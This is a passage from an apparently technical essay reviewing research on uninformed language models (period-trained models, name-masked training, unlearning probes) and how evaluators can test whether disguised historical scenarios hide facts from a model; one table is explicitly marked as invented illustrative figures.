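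Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, compared a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 with GPT-4o. Both models continued passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, and a separate program estimated the date of each continuation from its style. The small model's continuations had almost the same spread of estimated dates as the real books. GPT-4o's continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century writing, even though the prompt gave the book's date. Showing it 20 examples didn't help.

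A smaller version of GPT-4o passed the program's test after further training on about 2,000 period passages. Human experts were harder to fool. In a separate test, they picked the authentic passage out of four 56% of the time and chose one by a similarly retrained model 30% of the time. A modern model can thus learn to imitate the surface style of an earlier period without consistently fooling a careful reader.

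Talkie and its twin allow a closer match. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions about English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. They checked whether a model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones.

| Type of question | talkie-1930 | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing a passage to fit a described author | 24.9% | 13.6% |
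| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The twin isn't generally weaker, so the difference must come from the training text. However, some of talkie's lead may come from having been trained on the books used for the questions. Many questions draw on a large library collection that historical models are often trained on, and the check for memorized passages covered four modern models but not talkie. When the models had to write their own answers, the historical ones were not competitive with commercial models.

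For the island crisis, a date limit removes too much or too little. Every yearly model in the table was trained on text about the Cuban missile crisis. Talkie wasn't, but its training data also contains almost nothing about nuclear weapons or the Cold War, so if it gave different advice, its lack of knowledge about the crisis would be only one of many possible reasons. Luo and colleagues mention a family of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, which could in principle include one just before the crisis, but those models have only 110 million weights and are designed to analyze text, not to give advice.

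### Training on text without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed names from the training text itself. A program replaced the names of people, places, organizations, products, events and so on with labels such as PERSON184, but left numbers and dates in. Each label stayed the same throughout a document but meant nothing outside it. For each model trained this way, they trained another of the same design on the same text with the names left in, so the two should differ only in what they learned from names.

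The program missed 10–13% of the names, according to a manual check of 50 documents. Cohen and colleagues think most of the missed names were rare. Some descriptions also fit only one person. For example, a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country, who was born in an island state there, still points to Barack Obama.

The table gives scores for the largest pair, with 3 billion weights each, after further training on each test.

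| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts), from memory | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| LAMA, with a supporting text | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages), from memory | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD, with the passage | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| FEVER (checking claims against evidence) | 87.5 | 94.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 40.8 | 45.5 |

Recall almost disappeared, while performance with a supporting text improved. The usual procedure also hides names in the test questions, replacing them with labels like PERSON184 that no model could recognize. For a smaller model, Cohen and colleagues list the same average recall, 2.9%, when the questions keep the real names, so the labels in the questions don't seem to explain the collapse. Hiding random words at the same rate reduced recall only from 34.1% to 28.7%, so it mattered that the hidden words were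 names.

The better scores with a supporting text fit the distraction effect. However, these models are very small and were trained on at most 20 billion tokens of text, so the effect may not hold at commercial scale.

Two less thorough approaches reduced recall much less. It fell only to 20.9% when Cohen and colleagues masked half of the names the program had found, and only to 28.5% when they took an ordinary model and continued its training on masked text. An evaluator therefore can't turn a deployed model into an uninformed one just by continuing its training on masked text.

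A model trained without names would be a good benchmark for a disguise meant to hide facts about named entities, but a poor one for the island crisis. Its training text could still include accounts of how one labeled country found another's missiles on an island in October 1962 and how the missiles were withdrawn. The model could therefore memorize the story and its date, and learn every type-level prior about superpowers.

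Cohen and colleagues also didn't test the ordinary models on masked text, which is what evaluators do. Their matched pairs would suit that experiment well. If masking the test made the ordinary model answer like its counterpart, masking would have nearly the same effect as never learning the names.

### Unlearning and suppressed knowledge

Unlearning means training an existing model further so that it loses its knowledge of one topic. Hua and colleagues attempted this by training GPT-3.5 on a history without the First World War. The resulting model stays close to the deployed one, which is a large advantage over a small model trained from scratch. Lopez-Lira and colleagues proved that evaluators who see only a model's answers can't distinguish forgotten knowledge from hidden knowledge, but this leaves open whether examining the model's internals could help.

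Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look inside with the help of renamed text. They take a question about a topic such as Harry Potter and make a copy with the identifying names replaced. The model processes both, and they subtract one set of activations from the other:

difference = activations for the real question − activations for the renamed question

The two questions share their grammar and most of their words, so the subtraction should leave mainly the effect of the name. Peleg and colleagues repeat this for about 100 questions, average the differences within groups and compare the directions of the averages. The directions should be similar if the model knows the topic and scattered if it doesn't. One version of the measure runs from 0, when all the directions are the same, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

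In all ten models tested, questions about invented authors scattered more than questions about Harry Potter, by 0.69 on average. Peleg and colleagues picked the layer in each model with the largest difference, which exaggerates the result, but a fixed layer about 80% of the way through also separated the two topics. However, the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world while the others concern separate authors, and unrelated names might scatter more even in a model that knew them all.

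They then applied five unlearning methods to three models. One method reverses normal training, making the correct answers less probable. After this training, Llama-3-8B's answers shared no wording with the correct ones, but the scatter had barely changed. The knowledge seemed suppressed but still present.

However, the measure can't prove that knowledge is gone. Across about 45 unlearned models, greater scatter was associated with less recovery of the topic when the prompt contained examples (a correlation of −0.51), but this recovery was close to zero for every method. For attacks that searched for a special string of text or altered the activations directly, greater spread on related measures was instead associated with more recovery.

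Using this method to check a disguise also assumes that the renamed text doesn't trigger the knowledge in question. If the model recognizes the Cuban Missile Crisis under both sets of names, its memory of the crisis appears in both sets of activations, and the subtraction cancels it. The result could look like ignorance even though the disguise has failed completely. An evaluator would do better to compare the disguised crisis with an invented one, like the decoys in a re-identification probe.

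### Allowing for other differences between the models

An uninformed model will often behave differently from an informed one for reasons unrelated to the knowledge it lacks, so the evaluator needs to know how much the two differ when neither has relevant knowledge. Suppose an evaluator asks talkie and its twin about the Munich crisis of 1938, after checking that no document about it leaked into talkie's training data. The table gives invented figures for how often each model recommends a territorial concession.

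| Scenario | talkie-1930 | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Munich crisis, real names | 50% | 20% |
| Munich crisis, disguised | 48% | 35% |
| Invented crisis in the same style | 45% | 40% |

Even in the invented crisis, the twin concedes 5 points less often than talkie. If that gap held in the other two versions, a twin with no memory of Munich would be expected to concede 45% of the time with real names and 43% in disguise. The twin's actual rates are 25 points lower than that with real names and 8 points lower in disguise. By this estimate, the disguise removed about two-thirds of the influence of the twin's memory.

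The estimate leaves out the twin's type-level prior. The twin was trained on many statements that concessions to aggressors lead to war, a lesson people drew largely from Munich, and it may apply that lesson to the invented crisis too. This prior could account for all 5 points, which the calculation treats as an ordinary difference between models.

The result would also apply only to the twin. A current commercial model might recognize a disguised Munich that a 13-billion-parameter model would miss.
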